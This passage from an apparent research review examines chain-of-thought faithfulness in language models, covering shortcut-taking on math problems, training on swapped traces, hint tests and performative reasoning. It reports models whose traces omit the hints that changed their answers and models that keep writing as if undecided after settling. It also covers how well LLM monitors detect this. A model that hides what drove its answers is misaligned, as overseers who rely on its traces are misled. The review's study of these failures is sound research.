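Three language models did the judging by majority vote, and no model judged its own solutions. They saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The audit is therefore close to the missing study of blind ratings, on a criterion that resembles sufficiency. It doesn't compare solutions to the same problem, but its published rates show how often flagged and unflagged solutions were right:

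| Model | Right answers that the judges flagged | Right when flagged | Right when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 17.8% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 43% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 7% | 14% |

For six of the eleven models, the two rates were within six points of each other. For the other five, flagged solutions were right 7 to 21 points less often. Problem difficulty alone should make flagged solutions less accurate, because models took more shortcuts on harder problems. The judges flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. So for several strong models, whether a solution relied on a shortcut barely predicts whether its answer is right.

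Errors by the judges may hide part of the difference. Experts labelled 300 of the solutions, and the judges agreed with them 75% of the time. The judges caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues infer that the true shortcut rates are higher than reported, but this doesn't follow for every model. At those rates, the judges would report too many shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%. False alarms must be rarer on some material, though, since the judges flagged so few of the easy solutions.

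Some shortcuts are also good arguments. In one problem, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that they think the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer, and a rater should give the trace full marks for cogency. Other shortcuts, such as inferring a general formula from a few cases, fail on sufficiency.

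The researchers also told the three strongest models from an earlier group to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest wording, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy never reflected real ability, though a user who only wants correct answers would still see accuracy drop by about eight points.

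### Training on swapped and scrambled traces

To test whether valid traces cause better answers, Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on the same school problems but changed the traces. One model learned from traces taken from other problems, always followed by the right answer. For others, the researchers scrambled the words and symbols in only the first part of each trace. Another model learned to answer without a trace.

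| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

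The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly within the training range without writing a valid trace. When asked about the bones of a shark, it wrote about canned peas and then gave the right number. But the model with no trace scored 88%, so the irrelevant text didn't help. Most of the test problems in that range are short, and both models could solve those without writing out the steps. At 15 operations the swapped model scored 20%, and on longer problems it did little better than a model that always answers 0. Valid training traces therefore made a very large difference on problems that need many steps.

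Scrambling a tenth of the sentences did not lower accuracy, although none of this model's traces passed the checker either. The model wrote a jumbled opening and then continued with normal sentences. The checker fails the whole trace because of the opening, even though most of the useful content remains. Accuracy fell as the researchers scrambled more of the sentences. A trace can therefore be useful to the model without being valid.

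Models trained on valid traces almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on correct traces that calculated everything in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The researchers also gave the original model familiar problem texts with a different question at the end. It then added unneeded steps more often, and most of these led towards the quantity that the usual question asked for. So a model may leave out unneeded steps because its training traces did.

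Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid. They didn't test whether the traces were faithful, and they warn against applying results from such small models directly to leading ones.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Swapped traces did much better in an earlier study of mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a grid. Each training trace was a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Models trained only on finished paths solved 10% of new mazes. Training on valid logs raised this to 80%, and training on swapped logs, which came from unrelated mazes, raised it to 83%. When the training mazes were of another type, the model trained on swapped logs solved 89% and the one trained on valid logs solved 56%.

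Here the traces clearly helped, whether or not they were related to the problem. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder school problems need a longer chain of calculations, whereas unfamiliar mazes differ only in the layout of a fixed-size grid. That may explain why swapped traces failed on long school problems, but not why irrelevant traces were so much better than none.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that trace validity doesn't reliably predict correct paths, because only 52% of correct paths on the hardest mazes came with a valid trace. But this again measures how often correct answers have valid traces, which doesn't show how well validity predicts correctness. Any valid trace should come with a correct path, since their checker passes a trace only if its search is legal, reaches the goal and yields the same path as the model's answer.

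Further training can make correct answers less likely to come with valid traces. When the researchers rewarded correct paths and ignored the logs, one model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with valid logs fell from 81% to 43%. In a second model, that share rose slightly.

### Question answering and what readers preferred

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test with questions about short texts. One asked where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. The trace named the type of question ("during", in this case) and quoted the relevant fact from the text, and the researchers could check both parts automatically. They trained small models on correct traces, on traces with the wrong type and the wrong fact, or on no traces, always with the right answer.

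| Dataset and model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates), Llama 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| MARCO (web searches), Llama 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| bAbI (simple stories), Llama 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

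Training with correct traces gave better results than training with incorrect ones in three of the six rows and worse results in the other three. A larger Llama model did better with correct traces on CoTemp QA (82.0% against 79.3%), the reverse of the small models' result. In four of the six rows, training with no traces worked better than training with correct ones, so these tasks may not need written steps. They are a weak test of whether good steps help when a model needs them.

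Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, but the main text doesn't explain how they calculated this. If it is the share of all problems on which both the trace and the answer were correct, it will be low whenever models rarely write correct traces, even if right answers nearly always follow those traces. They also report that the Llama model gave wrong answers after correct traces in 94.76% of MARCO samples, which can't be a share of all samples because the model got a third of the answers right.

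The researchers found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers, but they ran the test on models that had learned to write incorrect traces, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has learned to write correct ones. The scoring is also strict. In one example, a trace counts as incorrect because the model labelled the question "equal" instead of "during", even though it quoted the right fact.

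In the same study, 100 people rated traces on a five-point scale. Each of four groups saw one kind: long traces by DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or the short correct traces in two parts. The average rating for whether the reasoning helped people understand why the model reached its conclusion was 3.31 for the R1 traces, 4.29 for the explanations, 4.53 for the summaries and 4.86 for the short traces. People also found the R1 traces far more demanding to read. Yet the R1 traces were the best training material for all but one of the models tested, and the short traces were the worst.

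So the kind of trace readers prefer can be poor training data. The ratings don't show whether readers could pick out right answers, because the study didn't compare each rating with the correctness of the answer. They also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, even though one question was about why the model reached its conclusion.

### Training on traces with wrong answers

Several studies trained models on traces that end in a wrong answer. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared training on about 22,000 mathematics traces with right answers and on about 26,000 with wrong ones, drawn from the same 3,000 prompts. Models trained only on the wrong ones still made most of the gains. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), training on such traces sometimes improved a model more than training on correct solutions written by people, perhaps because the traces were closer to the way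 the model writes. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on a mathematics competition after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces and 43.3% after training on the 421 with right answers, but the difference may be due only to the larger set's size.

These results show that a right final answer isn't essential in training data. They are weaker evidence on whether valid steps are essential, since about half the steps in the wrong solutions described earlier were correct. A model can learn how to set up an equation from a solution that later goes wrong.

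Training on valid traces may also help simply because more of them have right answers. *VeriCoT* trained one small model on traces that had passed its logic check and another on a random selection of traces. Accuracy on logic puzzles was 51.1% with the verified traces and 47.3% with the random ones, and on biomedical questions it was 79.7% and 78.5%. The paper attributes the gain to the larger share of right answers among the verified traces, so it isn't clear that valid reasoning added anything.

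### The same reasoning at greater length

Raters of human arguments tend to favour longer texts, so it matters whether length itself helps a model answer correctly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same mathematics questions and paired short and long traces that followed the same plan, with the long trace at least 50% longer. The longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more accurate for five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

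When traces were not matched by plan, longer ones were right less often, because models tend to write more when an attempt goes badly. This is again an effect of difficulty, which can appear even among answers to the same question. When longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of the work, whereas restating a step made no difference.

Wang and Reid also rewrote traces in concise and wordy versions with the same facts, operations and intermediate values, and hid the numbers so that models couldn't copy the answer. The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though many individual differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In a related test, padding the concise version with fluent but irrelevant text had little effect. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* adds an experiment with quiz questions, in which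 naming a candidate answer in the trace made models more likely to give it, whether or not it was right.

An LLM judge checked whether each rewrite preserved the original reasoning. It accepted the wordy versions more often than the concise ones, by 2 to 34 percentage points depending on the test.

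## Whether the text shows what produced the answer

A step can be valid and still have no effect on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace affected the answer, then tested whether language models could find the influential steps by reading the trace. Even models trained for this task did poorly on traces that reached the right answer.

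### Steps that change the answer

Du and colleagues cut each trace off after every step and had the model finish it 50 times from each of these points. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the first $t$ steps. The importance of step $t$ is the change it makes to that probability:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}.$$

With 50 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so neighbouring estimates often differ by 10 points by chance. To separate real changes from noise, the researchers fitted a line that stays flat for long stretches and occasionally jumps. They counted a step as consequential if the line jumped there and the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points.

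One trace for a geometry problem contains two similar self-checks. The first is "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the probability of the model's final answer stays the same after it. The second is "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which leads the model to find a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%. The second check is more specific, but a reader could not tell from either sentence that one of them decided the answer.

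To see how much the text reveals in general, the researchers asked four Qwen models to rate the importance of every step. They also trained versions of the same models, which they call critics, on the measured values. The traces came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which solved mathematics problems without its long "thinking" mode. About 2% of the steps were consequential. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are high when consequential steps come near the top of a ranking:

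| Method | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.07–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

A random ranking scores about the same as the share of steps that are consequential. The ceiling is below 1 because the labels are noisy. The researchers estimated it by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half. The best untrained judge beat the random ranking but scored only a ninth of the ceiling on one test set and a sixth on the other.

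The critics may do well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step is often easy to identify. In many of those traces, the model reaches its wrong answer only at the very end, so the consequential step is the one that states the answer.

These models had to find consequential steps, which is a different task from rating an argument. But a rater of argument quality reads the same text without looking for these steps, so it is unlikely to find them more reliably.

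A step can also be essential to an argument and have no measured importance, so low importance doesn't prove that a step is merely decorative. If a model always works out some intermediate value correctly, its continuations will include that calculation whether or not the trace already does, and the step that contains it will leave the probability unchanged.

### Progress towards the right answer

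In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method but counted correct answers instead of matches to the model's original answer. They defined the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model answers correctly when it continues from there, and estimated it from 128 continuations.

For six models on a mathematics competition, 36% to 62% of traces with right answers contained a sharp rise in potential. Some rises came at steps that a mathematician would also recognize as insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetric. Others were harder to explain. In one trace, potential rose little when a small Qwen model completed what looks like the hard part, and the real obstacle was a simple-looking calculation near the end. A rater who judges which steps matter most to an argument will go by what is hard for people, which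 may differ from what is hard for the model.

In up to 20% of traces with right answers, depending on the model, the potential stayed near zero until the very end. Bachmann and colleagues associate this pattern with guessing, and in one case the model wrote that its reasoning didn't support its answer. Argument quality should be informative here, because a rater who checks sufficiency would notice that the reasons don't lead to the conclusion, as in the muddled notebook trace.

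Although single steps rarely matter, whole traces clearly do. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, gave five models all or part of a trace and made them answer at once. A model's own full trace raised its accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no trace. The researchers then tried three substitutes of the same length:

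| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −4 to +4 |
| A trace for another question | −18 to +3 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | 0 to +11 |

The gain therefore depends mostly on the trace's content about the particular question. This contrasts with the maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, where swapped traces helped as training material. But the gain doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the answer, because a trace containing the right answer followed by a made-up justification would also raise accuracy.

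### Hints that the trace leaves out

Hint tests, like the one by Chua and Evans, measure disclosure more directly. *CRoS* (2026) adds wrong hints to questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. When the model switches to the hinted answer, an LLM judge decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance.

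The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that suggested answers and other biasing features of a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), the source of the earlier 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so a rater who favours length would tend to favour the less faithful ones.

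*Lie to Me* extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and was 53.9% for hints that exploited sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the explanations given with the final answers. Someone who reads only those explanations will therefore miss many influences that appear in the trace.

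Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show what a good argument without disclosure looks like. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a multiple-choice mathematics problem. When the researchers added a hint towards the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A rater would have nothing to mark down. (One pair of answers can't prove that the hint made the difference, since the model might have reached B on another attempt. Only repeated sampling with and without the hint can show that.)

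A trace can also mention a cue without any of its steps affecting the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 anecdotes about whether someone had behaved badly, then repeated the test with a cue suggesting the less popular verdict. The model's agreement with that verdict rose from 37% to 95%. Without the cue, 58% of the traces contained a step that affected the answer, compared with 15% with it. In most of the cued traces, the model was going to give the same answer from the start, whatever it wrote about the cue.

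The model's internal state can show the influence of a hint before the text does. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. A probe of the model's state before it wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire trace, and a probe of its state after the reasoning did better than that language model.

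The hint experiments don't show whether traces with good arguments hide the hint's influence more or less often than traces with bad ones, because the researchers counted how often traces acknowledged the hint but didn't grade the arguments. To test this directly, researchers could collect cases in which a hint changed the answer, have raters who hadn't seen the hint grade the arguments, and compare the grades of traces that mention the hint with those of traces that don't.

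### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model sometimes settles on an answer early and keeps writing as if it were still undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by predicting the final answer from part of a trace in three ways:

- A probe read the model's internal activations.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose at once.
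- A monitor, which was another language model, read the partial trace and named the answer it pointed to, if any.

If the probe and the forced answer are right much earlier than the monitor, the model has an answer that doesn't yet appear in the text. This happened often on MMLU, where the questions mostly require recall, and much less on the graduate science problems of GPQA-Diamond. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of 0 means that both rose at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was partly performative on the hard questions too.

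"Performative" is a strong word for a trace written after the model has settled on an answer. People who already know an answer may still write out a sound justification for it, and a model may do the same. Such a trace misleads readers who take it as a record of when the model reached its answer, but it may still be a good argument for that answer.

Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe showed large shifts in the model's answer. The evidence was mixed on whether these passages appeared at the same point in the trace as the internal shifts. Kim and Yang's structure score would penalize some of these traces for text that reflects real uncertainty.

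In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven benchmarks. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model's internal state gave the right answer a probability above 30%, and whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% came after the internal signal had stabilized.

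Li and colleagues support their reading by showing that the model's answer never changed during those late steps. This adds little, because they had defined the steps by the lack of change in the signal. Their finding that accuracy stayed almost the same when they replaced the text of such steps with other text is more convincing.

### Tasks that need the written steps

The contrast between recall questions and graduate science problems fits a wider pattern: traces are more informative when a model can't do the task without them. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly all traces for hard competition problems, but in fewer traces for easy problems. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which traces affected answers more when problems required more computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which plants errors in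 traces to see how they affect what the model writes next, also links a trace's causal role to task difficulty.

Li and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this, since the internal signal and the text agreed less in settings where writing out reasoning improved accuracy more. Their measure may explain the difference. If a long derivation states its result only at the end, the measure counts a mismatch at every step once the internal probability passes 30%, even if the earlier steps contain the calculations that raised it.

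If the pattern holds, better-argued traces could on average be less faithful, in this causal sense, across questions of mixed difficulty. On an easy question, a model can write a tidy, complete argument that had no effect on its answer. On a hard question, its trace may be full of false starts but contain the steps that determined the answer. This remains a prediction because nobody in these studies rated the arguments.

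### Expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, asked experts to label individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. Four models wrote the traces, for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The published counts can be compared with correctness:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
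| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is

$$\phi = \frac{605 \times 204 - 185 \times 189}{\sqrt{790 \times 393 \times 794 \times 389}} \approx 0.29.$$

Faithful traces had correct answers 76% of the time, and unfaithful ones 48% of the time. The relation is modest, and differences between the subjects and models may account for part of it.

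The data the researchers released differ somewhat from these counts. Angdembay and colleagues found 682 faithful and 107 unfaithful traces with right answers, and 281 faithful and 233 unfaithful traces with wrong answers. By those figures, 14% of traces with right answers and 45% of traces with wrong answers are unfaithful, and phi is about 0.35.

The labels are the larger problem. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a model's real reasoning path, so the labels come from two experts who looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the total, followed by selective explanation at 20%. The experts also looked for contradictions and irrelevant reasoning.

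A rater of argument quality looks for much the same flaws. Skipped steps make an argument less sufficient, irrelevant reasoning makes it less relevant, and a premise that contradicts another is not acceptable by Govier's standard. FaithCoT-Bench therefore partly measures argument quality, and the link it finds between faithfulness and correctness is partly a link between bad arguments and wrong answers. If the experts knew or worked out which answers were wrong, they also had more reason to search those traces for gaps.

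The experts agreed closely, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97. But they reached these figures after discussing their disagreements, and they discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Close agreement also can't show that the signs in the text match what happened inside the model.

There is limited evidence that the labels capture more than the quality of the text. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to recognize traces in which an undisclosed hint had changed the answer. Those probes also separated the traces that the experts had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful, but only for some models and sources of questions.

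### Judges on FaithCoT-Bench and on planted faults

LLM judges matched the experts' labels better than the other methods did. In Shen and colleagues' study, a judge that assessed the whole trace averaged F1 scores across the four subjects of 74 and 71 out of 100 for traces by two small open models, 57 for GPT-4o-mini and 47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. But a lower share of unfaithful traces could explain much of the decline, because F1 tends to fall when there are fewer of them to find. The average for random guessing also fell, from 40 for each of the small models to 26 for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

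Angdembay and colleagues compared several detectors of unfaithful traces with a crude rule that marks every wrong answer as unfaithful. The rule correctly ranks a pair of one faithful and one unfaithful trace 70% of the time, counting ties as half. None of the automatic measures they tested on the text or on the model's answer probabilities clearly beat it. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the traces without the answer key, ranked such pairs correctly 78% of the time. It did so 83% of the time among traces with right answers and 68% among those with wrong ones.

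The judge's advantage is to be expected if the labels depend on the text, because the judge and the experts read the same words. A common causal measure removes each step in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that an answer should depend on faithful steps. But traces that the experts had labelled unfaithful scored higher on this measure than those they had labelled faithful.

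The measure and the experts may have been assessing different things. Angdembay and colleagues suggest instead that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while an answer that rests on a rationalization depends more on the rationalization's exact wording. They found the same reversal with planted hints, where the labels came from an intervention instead of a reader. This favours their explanation and shows that sensitivity to a missing step is a poor test of faithfulness even when the labels don't come from experts.

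Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by planting the faults. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. In one version of each solution, a language model rewrote a middle step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. In other versions, the researchers deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. Three judges then assessed the results:

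| Task | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the altered step when asked about that step | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| Flagged the original step | 11% | 30% | 10% |
| Flagged an error somewhere in the altered solution | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Flagged an error in the original solution | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| Named the right step in the altered solution | 58% | 56% | 68% |

The judges did fairly well when they knew which step to check, but they raised many false alarms on whole solutions. If half of a set of solutions contained a planted fault, only 70% of the solutions flagged by o4-mini and 62% of those flagged by GPT-4.1 would contain one.

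The three judges also scored traces with missing steps too highly. When 70% of the middle steps were deleted, their average completeness scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with a reference score of 2.2. The reference score came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, and not from people. The FaithCoT-Bench experts cited skipped steps more often than any other sign, so a judge may agree with them overall and still be unreliable on their main criterion. All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

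By this report's definitions, *C2-Faith* tests trace validity and completeness. Its altered solutions can't be judged faithful or unfaithful, because no single computation produced any of them. The benchmark therefore measures whether judges notice bad arguments, and FaithCoT-Bench probably measures much of the same ability.

### Looking inside the model

Other methods are designed to compare the text with the model's computation. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use circuit tracing, which estimates how features inside a model contribute to its next word. Tracing every word of a long reasoning trace would take too much computation, so they select a few informative words in each sentence. They then build two graphs of the reasoning trace. One connects the sentences according to their traced circuits,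 and the other according to the model's representation of the text. They treat a large distance between the graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness.

This detector achieved the best results so far on FaithCoT-Bench, where the labels came from readers who saw only the text. A high score therefore shows that the detector agrees with those readers, but it can't establish that the circuits reveal unfaithfulness the readers missed.

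Jia and colleagues ask how information flows from the prompt $P$ through the trace $C$ to the answer $A$. They call a trace complete if

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0,$$

which means that, for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. A hint that affects the answer without appearing in the trace violates this condition. One of their measures blocks the model's attention from the answer to the prompt and records how far the answer changes. Another uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the trace.

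They checked these measures on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but a measure of how much the answer changes without the trace ranked the DeepSeek model higher. The check is weak because an uninformative measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

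### A measure with no consistent link to correctness

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the support that a trace states with the support that the model uses. A language model first identifies which earlier steps, $S_i$, are needed to justify each step $A_i$. The remaining earlier steps are $R_i$. With $q$ for the question, and with the final answer counted as the last step, unfaithfulness is

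$$U = \frac{\sum_i I(A_i; R_i \mid q, S_i)}{\sum_i \left[ I(A_i; S_i \mid q) + I(A_i; R_i \mid q, S_i) \right]}.$$

Here $I$ measures how much one part of the trace helps predict another. In the sound notebook trace, the total of £20 should depend on the £4 and the £16. If the model's prediction of the total also depended on an unrelated earlier remark, $U$ would rise.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues privately gave models an answer and told them not to mention it. On three datasets, the score for the answer step rose from 3–5% to 5–8%. The change is in the expected direction but small, perhaps because the formula counts dependence among steps, and an influence that goes directly from the prompt to the answer can affect the score only indirectly.

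The researchers then compared the scores of right and wrong answers using Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a random wrong answer has the higher unfaithfulness score minus the probability that a random right answer does. The results for their largest model were:

| Dataset | Whole trace | Answer step only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | 0.15 | −0.12 |
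| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine facts) | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The signs change between datasets, and four other models showed no consistent pattern either. For labels with only two values, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two shares, so the published FaithCoT-Bench counts give 0.28, not far above the largest figure in this table. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues found relations in both directions.

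On the answer step, their unfaithfulness scores did correlate with the model's uncertainty about the answer, at 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the model and dataset. Part of this correlation may follow from the scoring formula. If the supporting steps already make the model certain of its answer, the other steps have nothing left to add, and the score will be close to zero.

### Why the definitions disagree

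The four notebook traces from earlier show how the verdict depends on the test. The last column assumes particular facts about the model:

| Trace | Answer | A reader looking for gaps | A hint test | Resampling from each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Faithful | No hint to disclose | No consequential step, if the model nearly always gets £20 |
| Misread | Wrong | Faithful | No hint to disclose | The misreading is consequential, if the model usually reads the offer correctly |
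| Muddled | Right | Unfaithful | No hint to disclose | Only the last line is consequential, if the model guessed |
| Hinted | Right | Faithful | Unfaithful | No consequential step, if the hint settles the answer |

The tests also relate to correctness in different ways. A reader who looks for gaps and contradictions will find more of them in traces that reach wrong answers, so labels like those in FaithCoT-Bench should correlate with correctness even if they contain no information about the model's computation.

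Liu and colleagues measure whether the model relied on the steps its trace presents as support, which can be false. The misread trace could score as highly faithful because each of its sums depends on the numbers before it. A model can also reach a right answer by relying on steps its text doesn't use. There is therefore little reason to expect faithfulness scores to consistently rise or fall with correctness.

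Resampling could even show that traces that affected the answer end in wrong answers more often than traces that didn't. This could happen over a mix of easy and hard questions, because models usually get easy questions right and their traces for those questions contain fewer consequential steps.

In a hint test, the researchers' choice of hints largely determines the relation between faithfulness and correctness. Every case *CRoS* counts ends in a wrong answer because the hints are wrong, and a test with only correct hints would count only right answers. Neither test can show whether faithful traces lead to right answers more often. If researchers pooled the two kinds of test, the correlation would depend on how many hints of each kind they planted and how often models acknowledged each kind.

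## Cross-examining models on moral questions

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers can't check whether a well-argued verdict is correct, but they can test how well a model defends its verdict. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) questioned nine models about their arguments on 200 dilemmas. Two LLM judges then scored the answers on Govier's criteria of acceptability, relevance and good grounds.

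### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

The questions come from the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning. An argument from expert opinion, for example, concludes that a claim is true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. An argument like this creates only a presumption, which new information can overturn.

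Each scheme has a list of critical questions about its usual weak points. For expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) argues that every critical question tests acceptability, relevance or sufficiency. The question about the field tests whether a premise is acceptable, and the question about other experts tests sufficiency. The lists cover only common ways an argument can fail, so good answers to all the questions don't guarantee a cogent argument.

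*Evaluation of LLM Reasoning via Argument Schemes* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, 2024) had already proposed using argument schemes and critical questions to evaluate language models in ethical debates.

### One dilemma through the four phases

Henselmans and colleagues took their dilemmas from MoralChoice, a survey introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). They used its 680 "high-ambiguity" scenarios, in which neither of two actions is clearly preferable, as their source. In one scenario, reproduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), a driver on a forest road has hit and severely injured a deer. The survey offers a choice between driving away and killing the deer to end its suffering. Henselmans and colleagues dropped these options and let the models answer freely.

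In the first phase, the model gives its verdict. The researchers keep the reasoning it writes beforehand separate from the justification it shows the user. Suppose that a model decides to kill the deer and writes the two texts in this made-up example:

| | Reasoning | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The deer won't recover. Killing it quickly would end its pain, and sparing an animal pain matters most here. | If you drive away, the deer could suffer for hours and another car might hit it. Killing it prevents both. |
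| Scheme | Value-based practical reasoning | Argument from consequences |
| Some critical questions | Is it true that the deer won't recover? Is there another way to spare it pain? Would killing it harm some other value? | How likely is it that the deer will suffer for hours? What is the evidence? Would killing it have bad consequences too? |

In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text and adapts that scheme's standard critical questions to the case. It chooses from 13 schemes that the researchers thought relevant to moral questions, and can fall back on about 45 others. Value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it will achieve a goal that promotes some value, has 16 critical questions in the version that Macagno and Walton (2018) discuss in *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, while argument from consequences has three.

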